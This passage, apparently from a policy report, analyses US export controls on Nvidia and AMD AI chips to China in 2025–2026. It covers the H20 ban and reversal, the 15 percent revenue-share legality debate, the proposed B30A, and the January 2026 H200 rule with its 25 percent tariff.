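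Three months was also too short to show whether Huang was right. A data-centre company can test a Huawei chip in that time, but moving its software over takes longer, and a chipmaker needs years to build a new factory. The progress of Chinese AI models that summer is weak evidence about what a lasting ban would have done, because developers had trained those models largely on chips they owned before April.

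## The reversal of mid-2025 and the 15 percent revenue share

Three months after stopping H20 sales, the Trump administration agreed to let them resume. Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that it was applying for licences and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". The administration issued the first licences in August and demanded 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government had begun to discourage its companies from buying the chip. By late January 2026 Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licences, about as much as it had sold on an average day before the ban.

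### From an assurance to a licence

Huang met President Trump in Washington that month and then flew to Beijing, where he told customers the news. He also discussed it there on Chinese state television, Fortune (2025) reported. At about the same time, AMD won clearance to resume selling its MI308, according to Becher.

At that point Nvidia had been promised licences but had not received any. On 27 August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that a few Chinese customers now had licences. Nvidia hadn't yet shipped any H20s under them. According to the company's later filings, the government granted the licences in August.

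Officials linked the reversal to trade talks with China. In April 2025 China had restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and many weapons, and American manufacturers soon ran short. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the H20 was part of the deal to resume magnet shipments. The Commerce Department had also lifted licence requirements on chip-design software for China on 2 July, S&P Global noted.

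This explanation fits poorly with the one from April, when the government told Nvidia that H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers, because a supply of magnets does not reduce that risk. A government can reasonably accept one security risk to relieve another, and the American defence industry needs rare earths too. But the trade also gave Beijing reason to think that other chip controls were negotiable.

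News broke on 10 August that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day and said he had first asked for 20 percent. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Tom's Hardware, and that the approach could expand to other companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also presented it as a model for others, Fortune reported.

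Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the company would have owed $1.1 billion on those sales under the 15 percent revenue share.

### The arguments over the sales and the payment

Lutnick defended the sales by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, which would be good enough to keep Chinese developers working with American technology. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia placed more emphasis on the developers, whose tools and improvements make a chip more useful to its other buyers.

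These arguments conflict, because an obsolete chip won't keep developers loyal for long. They are compatible only if the H20 is good for running models but little help in building better ones, and reinforcement learning has weakened the second assumption.

Members of both parties opposed the sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected within days of Nvidia's announcement. Later that month a group of national security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick asking him to restore the ban. Their letter called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of Chinese AI.

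The payment then drew separate criticism, some of it from people who cared little about the chip. Six Senate Democrats urged Trump in an open letter to reverse the deal, according to Particle.news' *Trump Ties Nvidia and AMD's China AI Chip Licenses*. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, argued that officials should decide such cases on the best available security analysis, and that revenue would tempt them to approve sales they should refuse. Christopher Padilla, a senior export control official under President George W. Bush, said the arrangement resembled "bribery or blackmail, or both", according to Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025).

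The Progressive Policy Institute's point seems largely right. If H20 sales were safe, the government had no security reason to charge for them, and if they were dangerous, taking 15 percent of the revenue didn't make them safer. The payment also worked against the administration's aim of competing with Huawei. Nvidia would have to raise its prices or accept a lower profit, and it warned investors that a revenue share could "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements".

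### Can the government charge for a licence?

Critics argued that the payment broke a statute, took over Congress's power to tax and violated the constitutional ban on export taxes. The statutory objection looks strongest because it applies wherever Nvidia's chips are made.

The Export Control Reform Act, the source of BIS's licensing powers, forbids the government to charge any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the payment was "murky" even if the companies had made side deals outside the licensing process.

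The government could answer that BIS reviews applications for free and that the companies owe money only later, when they sell chips. The wording gives this argument some support, since it refers to the handling of an application and not to later sales.

Trump's own account of the deal makes that answer hard to defend. He said he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something" in return for approval of the sales. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a payment on the sales a licence permits is a fee connected with that licence. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which mainly concerns the later 25 percent payment on the H200, the Congressional Research Service says the ban on fees arguably covers even charges the government imposes under another law. It found no court decision interpreting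 the clause.

The State Department's annual fee on arms manufacturers is a precedent for charging companies that export sensitive goods, but it doesn't help the administration much. Congress authorised that fee in a separate statute, and Tom's Hardware notes that it doesn't depend on the value of what the companies sell.

Dong's objection about the taxing power starts from the Supreme Court's distinction between fees and taxes. An agency may charge for a service it provides, but only Congress can authorise a charge that raises general revenue. The 15 percent share is unrelated to the cost of reviewing an application. At $12,000 a chip, a licence for 1,000 H20s would bring in $1.8 million and one for 100,000 would bring in $180 million, although BIS would do similar work on each. The administration could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but their consent means little if they would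 have been denied the licences for refusing.

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has interpreted the ban broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargo, though it lets the government tax an exporter's income like anyone else's. The Court also allows user fees, which pay for services such as docking at a public port. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China*, in 1998 it rejected a charge on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax, even though Congress had labelled it a user fee. Erik Jensen, a legal scholar at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune that he couldn't see how the chip payments could count as a user fee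 either.

If the clause applied to the H20, the payment would probably be unconstitutional, but it may not apply. TSMC makes H20s in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to China from abroad, so they arguably aren't "exported from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the deal, conceded that this weakens the constitutional claim, and Dong acknowledges that some cases support the narrower reading. The Supreme Court has never settled the point. The H200 payment is more vulnerable to the claim, because the government requires those chips to pass through the United States.

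Even a strong legal argument needs a willing plaintiff, and Nvidia and AMD, which had the clearest grievance, had little reason to sue because they could have lost their licences if they won. Dong lists other companies that could claim an injury, including Huawei, which would face more competition in China, and American cloud providers that rent chips to Chinese customers. States that tax Nvidia's profits might also have a claim. The Export Control Reform Act blocks most ordinary challenges to BIS's decisions, but Dong argues that courts can still hear a claim that the agency broke an explicit prohibition.

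Such a case would have been hard to bring because the government had issued no regulation to challenge, and a competitor would have struggled to show much harm from so few sales.

### What became of the 15 percent

The government never turned its demand for a share of H20 revenue into a regulation. In August 2025 Kress described it only as an "expectation" that officials had expressed. By November Nvidia was reporting an expectation of "15% or more", and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) used the same words.

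It is also unclear whether anyone paid the government its share. Nvidia doesn't disclose in its annual report whether it gave the government any of its H20 revenue. On $60 million of sales, 15 percent would be $9 million, which is trivial for both Nvidia and the government.

AMD would have owed more, about $58 million, which is 15 percent of the roughly $390 million it earned from MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Gairola (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected another $100 million in sales the following quarter, which would add $15 million to the amount owed.

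In November 2025 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill to ban revenue shares tied to export licences and give the Commerce Department 30 days to return any money it had collected, according to congress.wiki (2025).

### Beijing discourages buyers

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Huang's visit. It wanted the company to explain whether H20s contained features that would let someone track or shut down the chips remotely.

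The suspicion stemmed from proposals by members of Congress to require security features in exported AI chips, partly so that the government could detect smuggling. Congress had not passed the proposals, and they were not evidence that the H20 already had any such feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had built-in vulnerabilities, but wrote in its annual report that the public questioning discouraged customers from buying.

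The pressure went well beyond this security question. According to Nvidia, the Chinese government encouraged companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed for China. This was mostly advice, and the government didn't publish a formal ban on the H20. But large Chinese technology companies could hardly ignore the advice, because much of their business depends on the government's goodwill.

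China's antitrust regulator added to the pressure on 15 September by issuing a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator reasoned that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as US export controls required.

Nvidia also warned that new energy standards for Chinese data centres could keep its products out. A government action plan endorses standards for a chip's computing performance relative to its power use and its memory bandwidth. If the standards set minimum levels, the H20 would be especially vulnerable because it offers 37 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with 206 for the H200.

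Taken together, China's measures look more like an effort to build up Chinese chipmakers, and perhaps to gain leverage in the trade talks, than a response to a suspected flaw in one product. The security concern may still have been sincere, since any government would worry about foreign chips that a rival could switch off.

### Sales after the reversal

Nvidia's figures show how little the American licences achieved.

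| Quarter ending | H20 sales to China | What Nvidia had expected or thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the ban | $7.1 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | None | About $8 billion without the ban |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | $2 billion to $5 billion if political obstacles eased |
| 25 January 2026 | About $10 million | None in its forecast |

The last sales figure is the $60 million in Nvidia's annual report minus the $50 million it had reported by October. At $12,000 a chip, $60 million buys about 5,000 H20s. Their combined peak computing rate equals that of about 750 H100s, compared with about 210,000 for the H20s already in China.

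Kress said in August that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter, and more if customers ordered more, so supply wasn't the main problem. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November, she reported that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Those two causes are hard to separate, but Beijing's discouragement was probably the main one. Chinese companies had stockpiled H20s before April, so some could wait, and domestic chips had improved. Some buyers may also have hoped for a better American chip. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s only months earlier, and neither stockpiles nor Huawei's progress seems enough to explain why that demand fell to almost nothing by the autumn.

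AMD was a partial exception, with sales of $390 million in one quarter, more than six times what Nvidia earned from the H20 in two. American AI chips were therefore still entering China in late 2025. Su attributed the sales to orders from very early in the year, before the ban and Beijing's campaign, and told investors not to take them as a sign of renewed demand.

### China as a second gatekeeper

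Until April 2025, Chinese companies bought nearly all the H20s they could get, so American policy largely determined how many reached them. After August, a sale needed the consent of both governments. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it could not offer a competitive data-centre product that "receives approval from both the USG [US government] and the Chinese government".

American licences therefore became a poor guide to what China would receive. Critics of the H20 sales feared a large addition to Chinese computing power, and defenders hoped to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's products. Both assumed that Chinese companies would buy the chip if Washington allowed it. Most of the expected purchases didn't happen, so the episode tested neither prediction. In August 2026 Nvidia was still leaving Chinese data-centre chip sales out of its revenue forecast, as it had a year before.

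Beijing's refusal may have had more to do with the H20 than with American chips in general. Chinese companies already owned more than a million H20s, and the chip was weak at training, so they could do without more of them fairly easily. Refusing a much stronger chip would hurt Chinese developers more. On the August 2025 call, Nvidia's Kress was already urging the US government to approve stronger chips from the newer Blackwell generation for China.

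## The proposed Blackwell chip for China and the generation gap

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a Blackwell chip for China, tentatively called the B30A and based on half of a B300, the company's flagship Blackwell chip. President Trump said that month that he might allow the sale of a reduced version of Blackwell. After meeting Xi Jinping in October, he continued to bar Blackwell sales to China, and by early December 2026 his administration had still not approved the B30A or any similar chip.

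### What Nvidia designed

A B300 contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks. Tom's Hardware expected it to have about half the B300's computing power and 144 gigabytes of memory. According to Blackwood in *Nvidia's new B30A chip*, Nvidia intended the B30A for training and kept NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nvidia planned a weaker card, the RTX 6000D, for inference.

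The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the most detailed analysis of the proposal, puts the B30A's TPP at about 30,000 and its memory bandwidth at 4.0 terabytes per second. These figures rest on press reports, since Nvidia never released the chip. The design would have let Nvidia shift production between B30As and B300s depending on what Washington allowed.

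On these figures, the B30A has 1.9 times the H200's TPP and about the same amount of memory, but 17 percent less memory bandwidth. It would have been better than the H200 for training but slightly worse for generating text for a single user, a task at which it would have been about as fast as the H20. TPP probably overstates its advantage in training, because the B300 and B30A have their highest TPP at 4 bits and Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode. The B30A's lead over the H200 would have been smaller in training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

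### Trump's offer and the October summit

On 11 August 2025, the day he confirmed the 15 percent revenue share, Trump said no other country would have the full Blackwell for five years. But he thought a deal on a reduced version was possible and suggested Nvidia could "take 30% to 50% off of it". That would have left a chip with 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20. Later that month, Huang told reporters that Nvidia was discussing a successor to the H20 with the government and that it was too soon to know the outcome, Fortune reported.

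On 29 October, on his way to South Korea, Trump called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with Xi, according to Evertiq's *Trump signals potential discussion with Xi on Nvidia's Blackwell chip* (2025). After meeting Xi the next day, Trump said they had discussed chips in general but not Blackwell. Fortune reported that Huang then said he had no current plans to sell Blackwell chips in China, adding "I hope so someday".

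That weekend, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", referring to the most advanced chips (Foundation for American Innovation, *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, 2025). Read literally, this didn't rule out the B30A, which was only half of the most advanced chip. But the administration never adopted that reading, and five weeks later it offered China the older H200 instead.

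Trump has since suggested that the refusal is temporary. In November 2026 he told Fox News in Shenzhen that in two or three years he would tell Nvidia, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) reported that later that month he again ruled out Blackwell sales to China and said Nvidia had two better chips on the way. The two statements are compatible if he meant that China can't have Blackwell yet.

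The policy didn't keep every Blackwell out of China. The Institute for Progress lists the RTX Pro 6000D, a downgraded card, among the Nvidia products that Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying by October 2025, so Beijing was the obstacle in that case. Full-strength chips seem to have arrived by other routes. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials feared Chinese companies had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor was among those offering B300s for resale in November 2026.

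### Why half a chip barely limits the buyer

AI developers care about how powerful the whole cluster is and how much it costs. Suppose an American company buys 50,000 B300s at the reported price of $53,000 each, for $2.65 billion. A Chinese company could match their peak computing rate, total memory and total bandwidth with 100,000 B30As. At the expected price of $22,500 each, it would pay $2.25 billion, about 15 percent less.

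The buyer loses that saving on everything around the chips. Each server needs processors, a power supply and a case whether its AI chips are fast or slow, so the Institute for Progress estimates that an eight-chip B30A server would cost 55 percent as much as a B300 server. Twice as many chips also need about twice as much networking equipment, and a very large cluster may need an extra layer of switches. For every $100 that the American company spends, the Chinese one would spend:

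| | B300 cluster | Equivalent B30A cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $71 | $78 |
| Networking between servers | $19 | $38 |
| Energy | $10 | $8 |
| Total | $100 | $124 |

The energy estimate looks too low. The Institute for Progress assumed that a B300 server would draw 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, because an H200 server draws 2.4 times as much as an H20 server. But the H20 has lost most of the H200's computing power, while the B30A would lose only half of the B300's, so two B30As would more likely use about as much electricity as one B300. That would raise the total to $126. Even if energy costs doubled, the total would be $136, which a large company or a government subsidy could easily cover.

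Splitting the work among more chips can also reduce utilisation. The Institute for Progress sees little reason to expect this for the B30A, because it would have the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed as the B300.

Halving the chip would thus have made China's computing power perhaps a quarter to a third more expensive. To restrict a buyer with plenty of money, the government has to limit the number of chips or allow only chips that, like the H20, offer much less performance per dollar.

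### Two ways to measure the generation gap

Officials often describe a chip as a generation or two behind, which refers to release dates. The gap can also be measured in performance, either per chip or per dollar. The table compares the chips by generation and performance. It counts generations back from Rubin, Blackwell's successor, and uses prices that the Institute for Progress collected in 2025.

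| Chip | On sale | Generations behind Rubin | TPP | Reported price | TPP per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2024 | 2 | 2,368 | $10,000–13,000 | 18–24 |
| H200 | 2024 | 2 | 15,800 | $40,000–55,000 | 29–40 |
| B30A | Never | 1 | 30,000 | $22,500 (expected) | 133 |
| B300 | Second half of 2025 | 1 | 60,000 | $53,000 | 113 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 (planned) | 0 | 133,000–200,000 | Not public | Unknown |

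Rubin's range comes from two published speeds. GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* gives 3.6 exaFLOPS (million teraFLOPS) at 4 bits and 1.2 at 8 bits for a 72-chip rack. The TPP per chip is therefore 200,000 at 4 bits and 133,000 at 8 bits. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on Nvidia's hardware, assumes that the 4-bit inference figure includes sparsity, which the export rules don't count, so the true TPP may be nearer the lower end.

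A rule based on release dates would treat the H20 and H200 alike because they belong to the same generation, even though the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. It would also treat the B30A and B300 alike. A rule based on performance per chip would make the B30A look like a real concession to security, because it does half the work of a B300, but the B30A offers more computing per dollar. The H200 offers only a quarter to a third as much computing per dollar as the B300, so it is weaker in a way that matters to the buyer. That gap depends on the H200's price, which would probably fall as newer chips replaced it.

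### Fixed and sliding limits

A limit on what China may buy can stay at a fixed level of performance or rise as Nvidia releases faster chips. BIS's thresholds are fixed, and the B30A would have had more than 18 times the 1,600 TPP allowed for dense chips. Trump's Shenzhen remark describes a rising limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described one when he suggested that Blackwell could go to China in 12 or 24 months, when it might be "two, three, four down their chip stack" (Washington Examiner, *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*).

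Nvidia's roadmap lists Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin Ultra should reach 100 petaFLOPS (100,000 teraFLOPS) at 4 bits, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, which gives it a TPP of 400,000. That is 25 times the TPP of the H100, which went on sale five years earlier, so TPP will have nearly doubled each year. Nvidia has announced nothing beyond Feynman. The projection below assumes that TPP keeps doubling each year after 2027, that another generation follows in 2030, and that an older generation's best chip becomes available to China when it falls far enough behind. It uses the higher figure for Rubin.

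| Year | Newest chip | Fixed at the H200's TPP | Two generations behind | One generation behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin: 200,000 | 15,800 (13 times slower) | H200: 15,800 (13 times slower) | B300: 60,000 (3.3 times slower) |
| 2028 | Feynman: 800,000 | 15,800 (51 times slower) | B300: 60,000 (13 times slower) | Rubin Ultra: 400,000 (2 times slower) |
| 2030 | Feynman's successor: 3.2 million | 15,800 (203 times slower) | Rubin Ultra: 400,000 (8 times slower) | Late Feynman: 1.6 million (2 times slower) |

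In 2026 a fixed limit and a two-generation lag would both allow the H200. By 2030 the fixed limit would still allow only the H200, while the two-generation lag would allow a chip 25 times as powerful. Trump's timetable is close to the two-generation lag, which would allow the B300 in 2028. His term ends in January 2029, so the decision could fall to his successor.

The figures for 2028 and 2030 are very uncertain. Some of the past growth came from putting more silicon in each package (the B300 has two dies and Rubin Ultra has four). This also raises the cost, so the gap per dollar should widen more slowly than the table suggests. If TPP grew by 50 percent a year after 2027 instead of doubling, the newest chip in 2030 would be 85 times as fast as the H200 but only 3.4 times as fast as Rubin Ultra. A sliding rule fixes the delay, so the performance gap depends on how fast Nvidia improves its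 chips.

A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, because Chinese chips can catch up with it. According to the Institute for Progress, the B30A has 2.2 times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which puts the 910C's TPP at about 13,600, not far below the H200's. Once Chinese companies can make plenty of chips above the limit, the limit mainly reduces Nvidia's sales.

### Which gap is safe?

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America should get the newest chips "first and most" and that American companies should be free to sell older generations around the world, according to Prokerala's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). He argued that this would lead other countries to build on American technology, and complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to practically zero. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans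 on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the related argument that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own.

Huang described the previous generation as "far inferior" to what Americans have. That is true of the H200, but it will be much less true of Blackwell, which becomes the previous generation when Rubin becomes the current one. A B300 has 30 to 45 percent of Rubin's TPP. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed letting the Pentagon decide when a chip is old enough to sell abroad, which would at least separate the decision from Nvidia's release schedule. Huang didn't say whether he liked the idea. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, rejected the approach, saying that selling the technology to China "allows them to compete with us".

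Opponents of the B30A made a similar argument in 2025. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at RAND, called its export "a drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls", Domino Theory reported. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that selling meaningful quantities would amount to "functionally ending the export control regime", according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*. His institute estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 without exports, and about four times as much with fairly modest B30A sales. For the first estimate, the institute assumed no chip smuggling. With smuggling at the 2024 rate, its figure is about 12 times, which is the fairer starting point and still implies a large loss of US advantage.

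Part of the disagreement is about the future of AI. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman argue that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or nearing a plateau. If it's accelerating, they favour controls as tight as the government can enforce. A lag of two generations, or about four years, might then be decisive, and bulk sales of older chips could shorten it. If progress is slowing, these sales would carry less risk and the commercial case for them would be stronger.

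None of these rules limits how many chips China can buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the most important question is how many H200-class chips China gets to buy: several million, or only a few hundred thousand. A million H200s have about the same combined TPP as 263,000 B300s, so a large enough order of older chips can provide more computing power than a small order of newer ones.

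## The H200 approval of December 2025 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule to carry out the decision, effective two days later. The rule limits both the performance and the number of chips China can buy, but the cap on the number is roughly a million H200s. The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff, so Nvidia has to bring chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China.

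### Why the White House approved the H200

Trump (2025) announced the approval in a social media post, writing that he had informed Xi Jinping and that Xi "responded positively". The post didn't specify who would count as an approved customer or how many chips they could buy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump said the Commerce Department was still settling the details and that other companies, such as Intel, would get a similar opportunity.

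In the post, Trump gave mostly economic reasons, saying the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. That is wrong about the H20, since Chinese companies reportedly ordered $16 billion worth in early 2025.

According to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), Trump concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. His officials had considered options ranging from allowing no AI chip exports to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

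Nvidia had made the same argument, telling the government in a report that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China. The Wire China, which reviewed the report, notes that it gave no timeframe and didn't mention how the two companies' chips differed in performance. The H20's failure probably helped Nvidia's case too. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* points out that Beijing spared Huawei a competitor when it told companies to stop buying H20s.

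An expert at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing rejected the comparison with Huawei, saying that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China and that China had no plans to match it for two years. The sixfold gap fits the H20, the best chip Nvidia could then sell in China, but not Huawei's Ascend 910C, which on paper has more than three-quarters of the H200's TPP. But a bigger problem with the White House's reasoning is that it compares individual systems and ignores how many Huawei can build.

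Officials also gave conflicting reasons for the approval. David Sacks wanted the H200 to challenge Huawei in its home market. Other officials dismissed the worry that the chips would help Chinese cloud companies compete abroad, partly because they expected the volume to be too low to matter, according to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. A volume that low would also take little business from Huawei. Sacks himself had doubts within days. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on 12 December, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

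No public report appears to describe an intelligence assessment that advised against selling the H200. The warning in the headline of YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) was about a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang. In October 2025 officials told Trump that they suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Huang disputes.

Democratic lawmakers and former officials have also asked whether money influenced the decision. Nvidia pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom in October 2025, and Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares a week before BIS issued the rule. YAC News acknowledges that the public filings recording these payments don't show any agreement linking them to the approval. Trump's representatives said independent managers bought the shares, and Nvidia said the donation was unrelated to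 its business interests.

### Which chips and buyers qualify

Under the rule, BIS reviews an application case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, is just below the TPP limit. The accompanying tariff covers it in a band that starts at a TPP of 20,800, so its TPP must be between 20,800 and 21,000. BIS seems to have set the limit just above AMD's chip. The B30A exceeds it, with a TPP of about 30,000.

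The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts all the memory a chip reads directly, whether or not it shares a package with the chip, so a designer can't stay under the bandwidth limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board. BIS says in its summary that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just below the limits, as it did with the H20. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

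The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from any other country, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

BIS made a matching change in the section of its regulations that contains the supercomputer controls. Nine months earlier, it had given the risk of chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer as its reason for stopping H20 exports.

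### Protecting American buyers

An applicant must certify that its exports won't delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. This condition covers orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia can't meet it just by showing that nobody in the United States is waiting for an H200. The applicant must also certify that production for China won't take factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

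Read literally, the second promise would rule out most new production of H200s for China. Makers of chips, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips, according to ABC News, and Nvidia could probably use any spare capacity to make Blackwells for American buyers. The promise is much easier to keep for H200s that Nvidia has already made. The scale of the exports BIS approved suggests it didn't read the promise so strictly.

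### How many chips the cap allows

The rule also caps China's purchases of each product at half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. The regulation measures both amounts in total TPP, while BIS's summary refers to shipments, but the two methods give the same result for a single product.

Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States by January 2026, according to a Center for a New American Security estimate cited in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*. With that figure:

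- American total: 2,000,000 × 15,800 = 31.6 billion TPP
- Chinese limit: 50 percent of 31.6 billion = 15.8 billion TPP
- Chips allowed: 15.8 billion ÷ 15,800 = 1,000,000 H200s

If the true American figure were 1.5 million, the cap would be 750,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites a similar estimate of just under 1 million, which it says is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

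A million H200s would have nearly five times the combined peak computing rate of all the H20s in China. They would fill 20 clusters of 50,000 chips, and each cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months.

Because the cap counts past sales, nearly all of this allowance was available on the day the rule took effect. It will grow slowly, since American buyers have moved on to newer chips and China can buy only one more H200 for every two more they buy. But each product has its own cap. AMD can sell MI325Xs to China on top of Nvidia's H200s, and the H100, which is also below both performance limits, could qualify for a separate allowance if Nvidia applied to sell it.

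A chip made specially for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero. The cap would therefore block a new chip like the H20 even if the requirement that chips already be on sale did not.

### Checks on customers and remote users

The rule bars military and weapons uses and requires the seller to describe the security of the buyer's site. BIS was also concerned about remote access through cloud services, so the buyer must have procedures for screening its cloud customers, and the seller must describe them to BIS. The seller must also list any remote users that are based in China, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or are owned by companies from those countries.

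The restrictions also cover models that customers train on computing power rented from a buyer. The seller must verify that the buyer will get BIS's permission before transferring such a model's parameters to any user not listed on the licence. The buyer also can't give a military user remote access to the model.

This last restriction fits badly with how Chinese companies release models. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the parameters of many of their models for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, and the rule doesn't mention open publication. If BIS treats publication as a transfer to undisclosed users, the restriction would be a serious obstacle for some of the most likely buyers. Otherwise, it doesn't cover the easiest way for a military user to get a model.

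### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application stated. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and link speed. The laboratory can test a sample it picks from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese owner and no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

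The test protects against a seller shipping a more capable chip than it declared. This risk was fairly small with the H200, a standard product whose specifications Nvidia publishes. The requirement matters more because it routes the chips through the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally have no reason to send them to China that way.

### How the government collects 25 percent

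On 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a very narrow group of chips. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), defines the group by two performance bands and names neither China nor any chip. The H200 fits the band with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X fits the other. The fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (White House, 2026), gives both chips as examples.

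The tariff exempts chips for large American data centres, research, startups, repairs, government and most other uses in the United States. In practice it falls on chips that are only passing through, as the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* also concludes. A sale to China works like this:

1. Nvidia gets a licence from BIS for a named Chinese buyer.
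2. It imports the chips from Taiwan and owes 25 percent of their declared value. On a chip worth $40,000, that is $10,000.
3. A laboratory in the United States tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China and doesn't get the duty back.

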